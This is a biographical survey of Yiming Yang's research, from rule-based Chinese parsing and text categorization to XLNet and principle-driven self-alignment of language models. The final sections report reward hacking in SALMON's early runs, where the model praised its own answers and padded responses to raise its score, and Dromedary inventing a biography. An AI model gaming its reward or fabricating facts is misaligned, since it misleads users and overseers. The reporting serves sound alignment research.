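# Yiming Yang: from text classification to language model alignment at Carnegie Mellon

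## Kyoto, Carnegie Mellon and text categorization, 1984 to 2014

Yiming Yang is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who works on machine learning for text. According to the biography in SIGIR's *Keynotes* (2024), she has been on the faculty since 1996 and holds a joint appointment in the Language Technologies Institute and the Machine Learning Department. SIGIR is the Association for Computing Machinery's group for information retrieval, the research field behind search engines. In 2023 it elected her and five others to its Academy, which honours cumulative contributions to the field. She became known for her work on text categorization, the task of assigning documents to predefined categories. She later co-authored papers on the language model XLNet and on self-alignment, in which a model produces most of its own training signal.

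Her doctorate in computer science comes from Kyoto University, but its date is uncertain without a thesis record. The computer science bibliography dblp gives 1996 in its entry *Yiming Yang 0002*, numbered to distinguish her from other researchers of the same name. Georgia Tech's *Dr. Yiming Yang*, a 2010 talk announcement, names the degree and the university but gives no year. The 1996 date looks late because her papers on Chinese sentence analysis appeared between 1984 and 1987, and by 1992 she was publishing from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. She also joined Carnegie Mellon in 1996.

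Supervision is the information from which a model learns what a right answer is, such as labels, demonstrations or ratings. In Yang's work up to 2014, it was mostly categories that people had already assigned to documents. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one or more categories. Yang's later career also involved language models, which learn to predict words or word pieces in text, and alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as people intend.

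### Hand-written rules for Chinese

Her earliest papers used no supervision of this kind. Chinese has few inflections, and the same characters often serve as verb, noun or adjective, so a program that tries every reading of a sentence soon has too many to process. Yang, Nishida and Doshita, in *Use of Heuristic Knowledge in Chinese Language Analysis* (1984), addressed this with about 200 "characteristic words", such as prepositions and auxiliaries, that help determine the grammatical roles of nearby words. Some, for instance, follow only verbs. Rules for each characteristic word picked out likely fragments of the sentence before the full analysis began. Where fragments overlapped, the program chose the one with the highest priority score and backtracked if the later analysis rejected it.

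On 120 sentences from a Chinese physics textbook, the program's first proposal was correct 94% of the time, and one of its first three was always correct. Few of those sentences contained conflicting prepositional phrases, so the team collected 80 that did. The program's first proposal resolved the conflict in 83% of them. In *Combining Prediction, Syntactic Analysis and Semantic Analysis in Chinese Sentence Analysis*, Yang (1987) added constraints on meaning and tested the larger system on over one hundred sentences. It typically built fewer than ten candidate sentence structures before reaching a correct one, down from several hundred.

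People had to write down all of this knowledge. The 1984 paper describes the priority measure as "determined largely by trial and error", and a new kind of text would presumably have required more of it.

### Learning from the Mayo Clinic's coders

Experts at the Mayo Clinic were coding about 1.5 million patient records a year, translating physicians' free-form text into the standard disease names that research and billing require. Yang and her Mayo colleague Christopher Chute set out to learn from these pairs of texts and disease names.

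Matching shared words, the obvious alternative, misses synonyms and links unrelated terms. "High blood pressure" has no word in common with "hypertension" but shares one with "fetal blood loss". A thesaurus helps if it suits the collection, but someone has to build it. In *A Linear Least Squares Fit Mapping Method for Information Retrieval from Natural Language Texts* (1992), Yang and Chute instead calculated the connections between physicians' words and the words in disease names.

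The method represents each text as a list of word counts, aᵢ for the i-th diagnosis and bᵢ for its assigned disease name. The program finds a table of weights, W, that converts the diagnosis counts into the disease name counts with the smallest total squared error, the sum of ‖Waᵢ − bᵢ‖² over all the pairs. With thousands of pairs, an exact solution may not exist, but a least squares solution always does.

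Yang and Chute illustrate this with three pairs of phrases. "High grade carotid ulceration" is paired with "artery rupture", "high grade glioma" with "malignant neoplasm", and "stomach rupture" with "gastric injury". In the solution, "glioma" has a weight of 0.5 towards "malignant", "high" and "grade" have 0.25 each, and "carotid" and "ulceration" have −0.25 each. These weights add up to 1 for "high grade glioma" and 0 for "high grade carotid ulceration". The negative weights cancel the misleading contribution of "high grade", which gives a purely linear method some sensitivity to context.

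Given a text that is not among the three, "severe stomach ulceration", the program ignores "severe", which it has never seen, and adds the weights for the other two words. The result is 0.5 each for "gastric" and "injury", 0.375 each for "artery" and "rupture", and −0.25 each for "malignant" and "neoplasm". The program then compares this result with each disease name by cosine similarity, which for plain word counts is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. "Gastric injury" scores highest at 0.74, followed by "artery rupture" at 0.56.

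For the real test they took 6,913 cardiovascular diagnoses from the clinic's 1990 surgical records, with 376 possible disease names. They trained the program on half of the diagnoses and tested it on the other half. Its top choice matched the human coder's for 84% of the test diagnoses, and the coder's choice was among its top five for 96%. With plain word matching, the top choice matched the coder's for only 15%. A parser that reduced words to their roots and merged some synonyms raised this to 17%, and Cornell University's SMART retrieval system, which gives more weight to informative words, reached 21%.

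The comparison was uneven because none of the rival methods learned from the 3,457 coded training examples. Most of the 63-point gap therefore reflects the value of those examples, and it is hard to say how much credit belongs to least squares in particular. Yang and Chute's own explanation supports this: the disease names contained only 20% of the words in the test diagnoses, while the training diagnoses contained 67%. The training and test diagnoses also came from the same hospital, year and branch of medicine, after two person-days of manual editing. A hospital could reasonably expect a similar benefit only if it had its own coded archive.

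Computing the weights for fewer than 3,500 pairs took about four and a half hours on a workstation of the time. Computing time for the standard method grows with the cube of the problem's size, which made it hard to apply to MEDLINE, the large database of medical literature. A federal grant summary on Grantome describes planned remedies, including discarding uninformative words and splitting the training data into manageable parts, fitting each separately and merging the results.

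### Expert Network and nearest neighbours

A second method, which Yang (1994) presented in *Expert Network*, avoided the fitting step by using a form of nearest-neighbour classification. The program stores documents that people have categorized. When a new document arrives, the program finds the k most similar stored documents and adds up their similarities for each category. It then ranks the categories by total, highest first.

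Suppose that a clinic has four notes on file and receives a new one, "ruptured stomach ulcer". Cosine similarity on plain word counts gives these values:

| Note on file | Category a person chose | Similarity to the new note |
|---|---|---|
| stomach ulcer ruptured yesterday | ulcer | 0.87 |
| ruptured aneurysm | aneurysm | 0.41 |
| ruptured leg aneurysm | aneurysm | 0.33 |
| ruptured neck aneurysm | aneurysm | 0.33 |

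With k = 3, the total for "ulcer" is 0.87 and the total for "aneurysm" is 0.41 + 0.33 = 0.74. The program picks "ulcer", although "aneurysm" would have won two to one if each neighbor had an equal vote. With k = 4, the total for "aneurysm" rises to 1.07 and the program wrongly picks it. Giving less weight to common words such as "ruptured" would help here, but the choice of k still matters. The threshold also matters when a document may belong to several categories. With k = 3, a threshold of 0.8 yields only "ulcer", and a threshold of 0.7 yields both.

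Adding new examples takes almost no computation, since there is no table of weights to recompute, but the program has to search its files for every new document. The files also have to contain something relevant. Yang, Chute and two colleagues encountered this limit at the third Text REtrieval Conference, a US government evaluation of search systems, where they used Expert Network to expand queries with extra words. In *TREC-3 Retrieval Evaluation Using Expert Network* (1994), they judged it effective for "routing", where each query comes with many documents already known to be relevant. It helped little with queries unlike the training ones, and they recommended ordinary word matching as the basic approach, with learning as a supplement.

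### Two comparisons of methods

At Carnegie Mellon, Yang turned to comparing methods under the same conditions. The first of these studies was on feature selection, which means scoring the words in a collection and keeping only those with the highest scores. A news collection contains many thousands of distinct words. Most of them don't help tell categories apart, and each one adds computation.

In *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization* (1997), Yang and Jan Pedersen tested five rules for scoring words on Reuters news stories and medical abstracts, with nearest-neighbour and least squares fit classifiers. The simplest rule, document frequency, counts how many documents contain a word. Information gain measures how much knowing whether the word is present reduces uncertainty about the category. A chi-squared test measures how far the word and the category depart from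 independence. The other two rules were mutual information and "term strength", which estimates how likely a word is to occur in one of two related documents if it occurs in the other.

Information gain and chi-squared did best. Using information gain with the nearest-neighbour classifier, Yang and Pedersen could delete up to 98% of the distinct words in the Reuters collection and slightly improve accuracy. Document frequency did nearly as well and takes very little computing. Term strength was comparable only until about half the vocabulary had been removed.

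Mutual information did poorly because it can rank a typing error above a useful word. It compares how often a word occurs in a category with how often it would occur there by chance. If a category holds 1% of a large collection, a typing error that occurs once, in a document of that category, scores log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6. A word that occurs in 500 documents, 400 of them in the category, scores log₂(0.8/0.01), or 6.3.

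In the second study, *A Re-Examination of Text Categorization Methods*, presented at the 1999 SIGIR conference in Berkeley, Yang and Xin Liu compared five classifiers. They trained them on 7,769 Reuters stories and tested them on 3,019 others, with 90 categories. Yang had championed two of the methods, nearest neighbours and least squares fit. The others were a neural network, a naive Bayes classifier (which multiplies word probabilities as if words occurred independently) and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between examples inside and outside a category.

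They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (p), the share of the program's assignments that are correct, with recall (r), the share of correct assignments that the program finds. The formula is 2pr/(p + r), so F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a program that puts every story into a category holding 1% of them has perfect recall but a precision of 0.01. Its F1 is 0.02, while the ordinary average of the two would be 0.505.

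The two ways of applying F1 to 90 categories give very different results here. One pools all the decisions, so the big categories dominate. The other computes F1 for each category and averages the scores, so a category with two stories counts as much as one with two thousand.

| Classifier | F1, decisions pooled | F1, averaged over categories |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.86 | 0.53 |
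| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Least squares fit | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Neural network | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Reuters categories vary greatly in size. The largest, on company earnings, had 2,877 training stories, and some had only one. All five classifiers score reasonably well in the pooled column because they can all recognize an earnings report. Yang and Liu's significance tests, which check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, put the support vector machine and nearest neighbours ahead on the pooled decisions and naive Bayes last. Category by category, the top three methods formed one group that was significantly better than the other two. The difference came from categories with fewer than ten training examples. All five methods performed about equally well on categories with more than 300.

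That last result matters more than the ranking. On this collection, the choice of method hardly mattered when there were plenty of labels but mattered a great deal when there were few, although even the best method then averaged only 0.53. The result for neural networks is based on a small one from 1999 and should not be generalized much beyond it.

### Reuters stories and Enron's mail

Comparisons of this kind require researchers to use the same data, and in the 1990s they often did not. In *An Evaluation of Statistical Approaches to Text Categorization* (1999), Yang reviewed published results on several versions of the Reuters collection and argued that many of the results were not comparable. One version contained many test stories with no category labels, so a classifier that assigned such a story to the correct category was penalized.

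David Lewis, Yang, Tony Rose and Fan Li described a larger and better documented collection in *RCV1: A New Benchmark Collection for Text Categorization Research* (2004). Reuters had released about 800,000 stories, a year's output from August 1996, with the codes its editors and software had assigned. Lewis and colleagues worked out how Reuters had assigned the codes in practice, found errors and published a corrected version with 103 topic categories. They also supplied a standard division into training and test stories, ready-to-use word lists, and scores for several classifiers. Other researchers could then compare new methods with these classifiers without rebuilding the experiment.

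Researchers could rarely get a real company's email, but US energy regulators had made Enron's public while investigating the energy trader, which collapsed in 2001. In *The Enron Corpus* (2004), Bryan Klimt and Yang cleaned the collection down to 200,399 messages from 158 users and proposed it as a test of sorting email into folders. The messages were already labeled because users had filed them in folders for their own use. But some people filed by project and others by sender, so the labels were inconsistent.

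News events have no fixed list of categories, because nobody can define next week's earthquake in advance. In *A Study of Retrospective and On-Line Event Detection* (1998), Yang, Thomas Pierce and Jaime Carbonell grouped past stories by event and also tried to flag the first report of a new event as it arrived, by checking whether it resembled any earlier story. Other collections had too many categories. In 2005 Tie-Yan Liu, Yang and colleagues applied support vector machines to Yahoo!'s web directory, which had hundreds of thousands of categories, and found the results inadequate because so many categories held very few pages. Siddharth Gopal and Yang addressed this problem in 2013 with a method that penalizes differences between a category's weights and those of its parent in the hierarchy, so a category with few documents can draw on what was learned from its parent's larger set.

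## Neural networks and XLNet, 2015 to 2021

By 2017 some text collections had even more categories than Yahoo!'s web directory. Wikipedia had over a million category labels, and one article can need several. The page on the potato, for example, belongs under "Solanum", "Root vegetables" and "Crops originating from South America". *Deep Learning for Extreme Multi-label Text Classification* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2017) applied a neural network to this problem. All four authors were at Carnegie Mellon, with Jingzhou Liu listed first and Yang last.

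Earlier methods for the task counted words and ignored their order. The new network, XML-CNN, represents each word as a list of numbers and slides filters along the text. Each filter scores every run of a few neighbouring words, so it can respond to phrases. The network divides the document into equal parts and keeps each filter's highest score in each part, which preserves some information about where a phrase occurred. A narrow layer compresses these scores, and a final layer scores every label.

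XML-CNN came first or second on all six test collections, the largest of which had 670,000 labels. On a Wikipedia collection with 500,000 labels, its top few choices were 12 to 15% more precise than those of the next best method. By 2020 other researchers were adapting pretrained language models to the task, and *Review of Extreme Multilabel Classification* (2023) describes XML-CNN as no longer competitive.

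### DARTS

XML-CNN had hand-designed layers. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) automated part of that design work. Its first author, Hanxiao Liu, was at Carnegie Mellon and then moved to Google Brain. Karen Simonyan was at DeepMind.

Earlier search programs built, trained and scored each network design separately. Two of the most successful searches had used 2,000 and 3,150 days of computing on a graphics processor (GPU). DARTS looks for a good small module, or cell, and stacks copies of it to form the network. Several operations are possible between two points in the cell, such as a sliding filter, an average or no connection. DARTS runs all of them and blends their outputs. Each operation o has an adjustable score αₒ, and its share of the blend is exp(αₒ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Three operations with scores of 1, 0 and 0 would have shares of 0.58,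 0.21 and 0.21.

A small change in a score makes a small change in the network's error. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network's weights, can therefore adjust the design as well. The full problem has one optimization inside another:

minimize L_val(w\*(α), α) over α, where w\*(α) is the w that minimizes L_train(w, α)

Here w stands for the weights, L_train for the error on training data and L_val for the error on separate validation data. Finding the best weights after every change to the design would take too long, so DARTS estimates them with a single training step and alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the design. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest shares, discards the weights and trains the resulting network from scratch.

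On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network had an error rate of 2.76%. The best design from the search that took 3,150 GPU days had 2.55%, but DARTS needed only a few GPU days. A rival method called ENAS took half a GPU day but was less accurate. Liu and his co-authors knew of no guarantee that their procedure would converge, and they ran it four times and kept the best cell. *D-DARTS* (2021) described DARTS as the most popular approach in the field but argued that two types of cell were too few.

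### BERT and its blanks

Pretraining is the first, general training of a language model on large amounts of text. The text needs no labels, because a program can hide a word and check the model's guess against it. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task using labelled examples.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) did this at Google with about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Their model was a transformer, a network that uses attention, in which each position in a text collects information from other positions through weighted averages. OpenAI's earlier GPT had learned to predict each word from only the words to its left, although the words to the right also help in interpreting a finished text. BERT learns from both sides. Its training procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or word pieces) at random and replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and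 the model learns to recover the originals.

The benefit was large when there were few labeled examples, the condition in which Yang and Liu's 1999 classifiers had done worst. RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, has only about 2,500 training examples. GPT scored 56.0% on it, and a BERT model of the same size scored 66.4%.

In June 2019, Yang, Dai and colleagues argued in *XLNet* that masked training had two faults. The first author is Zhilin Yang, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon and later a co-founder of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. He and Zihang Dai contributed equally, and they reversed the order of their names from their previous paper. Yiming Yang is the third author, followed by Jaime Carbonell and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, also of Carnegie Mellon, and Quoc Le of Google. Dai belonged to both institutions.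 Siebel Scholars' *Zhilin Yang* lists Salakhutdinov and William Cohen as Zhilin Yang's advisers. The same two grants supported Dai and Yiming Yang, but that alone does not establish that she advised Dai.

One fault is that BERT predicts each hidden word separately. Suppose a collection contains "New York is a city" and "Los Angeles is a city" equally often, and the mask covers both words of the name. The best separate predictions give "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. "New Angeles" then has a probability of 0.25, the same as "New York". A model that predicts "New" and then uses it to predict the next word can learn that "York" follows.

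The other fault is that the mask symbol never occurs in the text of a real task, so the model trains on one kind of input and works on another. Devlin and colleagues had acknowledged this and used the symbol for only 80% of the selected tokens, replacing 10% with random tokens and leaving 10% unchanged. Zhilin Yang and colleagues replied that this cannot remove the mismatch, because leaving many more tokens unchanged would make the training task trivial.

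### Predicting words in any order

GPT has neither fault, since it predicts one word after another and needs no mask, but it uses only the left side. XLNet keeps GPT's step-by-step prediction and varies the order of the steps. Take the sentence "She loves New York" and the order 3, 2, 4, 1:

| Step | Word to predict | Words the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New (position 3) | none |
| 2 | loves (position 2) | New |
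| 3 | York (position 4) | loves, New |
| 4 | She (position 1) | loves, New, York |

The sentence stays as it is, and the model is given the position of every word it uses. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, without assuming that the words are independent. Four words can be predicted in 24 orders. "York" comes before "New" in half of them, so over many examples the model learns to predict each from the other. GPT is trained only to predict "York" after "New".

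The objective is to find the weights θ that maximize

E_z [ Σₜ log p_θ(x_{zₜ} | x_{z<t}) ]

where z is a randomly chosen order, zₜ is the position that comes at step t, and x_{z<t} are the words at the positions that came earlier. E_z is the average over all orders. In practice the program draws one order at a time. It also skips the early steps, where the model has almost nothing to go on, because training on every step was slow to improve. The large XLNet model predicts only about the last sixth of each order.

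A standard transformer cannot do this unmodified. After step 1 in the example, the model has "New" and must next predict the word at position 1, 2 or 4. A standard transformer would give the same word probabilities for all three positions, although "York" is likely in position 4 and not in position 1. Left-to-right prediction avoids this problem because the word to predict is always the next one in the sentence.

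So the model must be given the position it is predicting. Its record for position 4 must leave out "York" while it predicts that word, but include "York" at the next step, when it predicts "She". XLNet therefore keeps two records for every position. The content stream holds the word and its context, and the query stream holds the position and the context without the word. At step 3, the model predicts "York" from the query record for position 4, which collects information from the content records for "loves" and "New". At step 4, the query record for position 1 can draw on the content record for "York". After pretraining, fine-tuning uses only the content stream.

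### A memory from Transformer-XL

The "XL" in XLNet comes from *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which addressed the fixed length of a transformer's input. A long document has to be split into segments, and a standard model processes each segment without information from the one before. Transformer-XL stores its internal records of the previous segment and uses them to process the next. Training does not adjust the stored records, which reduces the computation needed.

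This reuse requires a different way of marking positions. If the model numbered the words in each segment from 1, the tenth words of the old and new segments would have the same number. Transformer-XL instead encodes the distance between two words. Dai and colleagues estimated that it could use connections 450% longer than an ordinary transformer could.

XLNet adopted both techniques. The stored records work with permuted prediction because they depend on the positions of words in the text, so the model can use them regardless of the order in which it predicted the earlier segment.

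### XLNet against BERT

The fairest comparison used BERT's own data, about 13 gigabytes of text, and BERT's training settings. The XLNet team set their large model against the best of three versions of BERT on each test:

| Test | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| RACE (school reading comprehension) | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (finding answers in a passage, F1) | 85.5 | 87.8 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 87.3 | 88.4 |
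| RTE (the same question, with few training examples) | 74.0 | 81.2 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) | 94.0 | 94.4 |

XLNet was ahead on these and on the six other reported tests. Yang had helped create RACE in 2017, with Guokun Lai as first author. It contains nearly 100,000 questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils, and its passages are longer than those in most such tests.

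The team also trained XLNet on much more text than BERT, about 158 gigabytes for the final version, using 512 of Google's specialized chips for five and a half days. XLNet reduced errors even in text classification with abundant labels. On Yelp reviews, with over 560,000 labelled examples, its error rate in predicting the number of stars was 27.05%, against 29.32% for BERT. This contrasts with Yang and Liu's 1999 study, in which the choice of method hardly mattered once labels were plentiful, although some of XLNet's improvement must come from the additional text.

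A further experiment with smaller models separated the effects of the architecture and the new training objective. On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored 76.3, a model that combined BERT's masked objective with Transformer-XL scored 79.6, and XLNet scored 81.3. The architecture therefore contributed more than the new objective on this test. On RACE the objective contributed slightly more, but the total gain was under two points.

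### RoBERTa's answer

A month after XLNet appeared, Yinhan Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook and the University of Washington argued in *RoBERTa* (2019) that BERT had been trained too little. They kept BERT's architecture and masked objective but dropped a side task in which BERT predicted whether two passages belonged together. They also changed the masks from one pass to the next and trained for longer, in larger batches and on more text.

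| Large model | Text (GB) | Training sequences (billions) | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 13 | 0.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| XLNet, BERT's data | 13 | 0.3 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 94.4 |
| RoBERTa, BERT's data | 16 | 0.8 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| XLNet, first release | 126 | 1.0 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, longest run | 160 | 4.1 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |
| XLNet, revised paper | 158 | 4.1 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 97.0 |

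The 13 and 16 gigabytes of text came from the same sources but were cleaned differently. Trained on those sources alone, RoBERTa outperformed XLNet on two of the three tests, but it processed about three times as many sequences. In its longest run, RoBERTa processed about four times as many sequences as XLNet's first release and outperformed it. Yinhan Liu and colleagues concluded that masked training was competitive with the newer objectives, but acknowledged that the rival methods might also improve with more tuning.

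XLNet improved when trained with RoBERTa's settings, as the last row shows. It also led RoBERTa on RACE, by 85.4 to 83.2, but fell slightly behind on RTE, by 85.9 to 86.6. The two models' training texts were similar in size but not identical.

The smaller models better show how much of XLNet's claim held up, because they were trained for the same number of steps on the same sources. On SQuAD 2.0, the original BERT scored 76.3. The RoBERTa team's own version, with adjusted training settings and changing masks, scored 78.7 with the side task and 79.7 after the team dropped that task and drew each input from a single document. Together these changes closed about two-thirds of the gap to XLNet. XLNet's advantage was therefore real but much smaller than the first comparison with BERT suggested, and part of it came from Transformer-XL. Permuted prediction itself probably added a point or two on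 tests like these.

These scores are now only of historical interest, and neither objective became the standard for large language models. Nearly all of them are pretrained to predict the next token from left to right, as GPT was. Zhilin Yang and colleagues had objected to this approach, using the sentence "Thom Yorke is the singer of Radiohead" as an example. A left-to-right model processes "Thom Yorke" before it reaches "Radiohead", so a program that uses it to pick answers out of the passage may miss the name when asked who sings for the band. The objection is weaker for a model that writes its answers, because it processes the whole passage and the question before it starts writing.

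Fine-tuning XLNet and BERT still required labelled examples for each task. By 2021 Yang was also working on other ways to correct a model. dblp lists several of Yang's papers from that year, mostly on reasoning with language models, with Aman Madaan as first author and Niket Tandon and Peter Clark among the co-authors. One describes an attempt to improve a model's performance with ordinary-language feedback on its explanations.

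## Language models trained on written principles, 2022 to 2023

By 2022 the usual way to improve a language model with human judgements was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to another 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to give answers that scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

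For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₀, training the reward model r means minimizing

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the score, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty is there to limit reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good.

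A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from, so people have to rate new answers as the language model changes. Meta collected ratings weekly for its LLaMA-2-Chat model, for a total of 1.4 million comparisons. Cao, Lu and colleagues add in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) that better models need more expensive raters, and that people will eventually be unable to tell which of two answers is better. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. The choice of raters also matters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT learned the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not "human values" in any broad sense.

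### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human ratings of harmfulness with a short list of written principles. They gave a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, each time under a randomly chosen principle. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers under another set of 16 principles, and these comparisons replaced human ones in training the reward model.

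Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human ratings of harm. With too much training, though, it padded its answers with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The method still needed many human ratings, because it started from a model that RLHF had already made helpful and its reward model learned helpfulness from 135,296 human comparisons.

### Self-Refine

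Yang's first paper in this line of work, posted in March 2023, involved no training. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) continued the 2021 work on correcting models with ordinary-language feedback, but the model supplied the feedback itself. Aman Madaan is again the first author, and Yang is tenth of sixteen. One model drafts an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, up to four times. For example, when asked for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, it writes a loop, comments that the loop is slow and that a formula exists, and then rewrites the program with n(n + 1)/2.

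The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points. In conversation, GPT-4's refined replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its unrefined ones. Specific feedback helped most. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

In mathematics, Self-Refine's gain was at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain rose above five points, so the main difficulty was finding the error. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as a method that uses extra computation for answering instead of for training.

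### SELF-ALIGN

Two months later, in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to do without the RLHF-trained starting model. Zhiqing Sun of Carnegie Mellon is the first author and Yang is seventh of eight. The others worked at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The team started from Meta's LLaMA-65b, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. In their method, SELF-ALIGN, the model picks the relevant principles before it answers, whereas in Constitutional AI it revises an answer it has already written. The drawback is that all the principles have to fit into the prompt.

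One question Sun and colleagues asked the finished model was "What is the weather like in New York today?" It can illustrate each of the four stages.

LLaMA wrote the training prompts itself. It began with 175 tasks that people had written for an earlier project and produced variations on them. To get harder questions, Sun and colleagues listed 20 kinds that a model cannot answer or may well get wrong, including those that need legal expertise or real-time information. LLaMA proposed topics for each kind and then wrote questions on them. For example, "real-time information" and the topic "New York" could easily yield the weather question. Together, the two procedures produced 366,718 prompts.

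Each prompt went to LLaMA after an introduction of about 1,800 tokens, which contained 16 numbered principles and five worked examples. Under principle 7, the model must be candid about gaps in its knowledge. Under principle 8, it should recite what it knows, from Wikipedia for instance, when a question concerns something familiar. Principle 9 describes it as "static", with no real-time information. Each worked example includes "internal thoughts" that name the relevant principles before the answer. In the example about weather, the thoughts cite principles 3 (be helpful), 7 and 9, and the assistant answers that it has no weather data and recommends checking a forecast. Following this example, LLaMA should give much the same answer for New York. Filtering out poor answers left 258,878 pairs of prompts and answers.

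In a step called principle engraving, Sun and colleagues deleted the principles, examples and thoughts, and fine-tuned LLaMA on the remaining pairs of questions and answers. The model learned to answer the weather question directly with a statement that it has no data. This freed the 1,800 tokens for other uses, and the fine-tuned model did better on alignment tests than LLaMA with the full introduction.

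The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be too short, so Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt describing an "extensive" version of the assistant and used it to collect 358,777 longer answers from the model. A longer answer about New York, for example, might add where to find a forecast. They then trained the original LLaMA on the longer answers, leaving out the description.

The resulting model, Dromedary, got the weather question wrong. It began "Here is what I know about the weather in New York today" and went on to the city's population and land area. The opening resembles another worked example, about the alpaca's family, in which the assistant recites Wikipedia. Dromedary seems to have followed principle 8 rather than principle 9. It also failed on "Who is Zhiqing Sun?", although in one worked example the assistant answers that same question by saying it lacks the information. Dromedary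 made up a professor in Santa Cruz, born in 1966. Sun and colleagues present these as its two main kinds of failure, indirect answers and broken principles. Both occurred on questions for which the prompt had contained a sample answer, so a worked example did not guarantee a good answer even on the same subject.

### What Dromedary could do

The human-written material for Dromedary consisted of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five examples, fewer than 300 lines in total. Sun and colleagues counted 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT. The 300-line figure leaves out 910 question-and-answer pairs, adapted from the Vicuna chatbot project, that were used to train Dromedary to give its own name.

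The HHH evaluation measures how often a model picks the more helpful, honest or harmless answer from about 200 pairs. Dromedary scored 0.83, LLaMA 0.77 and ChatGPT 0.87. Most of the gain over LLaMA was in harmlessness, which rose from 0.71 to 0.91, or about ten more correct choices out of fifty. Helpfulness and honesty each rose by only 0.02, or one question. Dromedary had scored 0.85 overall before it was trained to give fuller answers. Sun and colleagues called this drop a "verbose tax" and could not explain it.

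TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Dromedary chose the true answer 69% of the time, a higher score than GPT-4's, but the two scores are not directly comparable because Sun and colleagues used a modified ranking method for Dromedary and took GPT-4's score from OpenAI. When the models wrote their own answers, 61% of Dromedary's were both truthful and informative, against 53% for LLaMA and 84% for Vicuna, a much smaller model trained on about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. With GPT-4 as judge, Dromedary beat OpenAI's older Text-Davinci-003 and lost to both ChatGPT and Vicuna. Training a model to imitate a good chatbot still worked better than training one without that help, but it requires a chatbot that someone has already trained.

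### SALMON

Dromedary had learned only by imitating answers. In October 2023 the same eight authors added reinforcement learning in *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Its reward model receives a list of principles along with the prompt and the answer, and scores the answer by that list. In Constitutional AI, the principles shaped the comparisons used to train the reward model, but the finished reward model received only the conversation, so changing its preferences meant retraining it.

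To make the training data, a model that had been through SELF-ALIGN wrote two answers to each of 9,800 prompts. The same model then judged each pair under ten principles, one at a time. The score was the difference between the log probabilities of choosing A and choosing B, averaged over both orders of presentation because models may favour whichever answer comes first. Each training example received a random selection of the principles, with some of them reversed, and the principle with the widest gap decided which answer should win. Sun and colleagues give this case:

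| Principle | Answer A | Answer B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A by 1 |
| Ethical (reversed) | 3 | 5 | A by 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A by 1 |

B is the more ethical answer, but the reversed principle favours the less ethical one, so A wins. Under the original principle, B would have won by the same margin. A reward model that ignores the principles and favours generally good answers will therefore get many of these examples wrong. Sun and colleagues also found that the reversed principles helped the reward model follow prohibitions.

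In early runs, the language model learned to hack its reward by giving general advice instead of a concrete solution, adding unnecessary teaching examples after solving a mathematics problem, and praising its own answers at the end. Correcting these habits with RLHF would require a new round of human ratings. Sun and colleagues instead wrote an extra principle prohibiting each habit, such as "The AI should avoid commenting its own response", and gave these principles to the same reward model during training, so that self-praise lowered the score instead of raising it.

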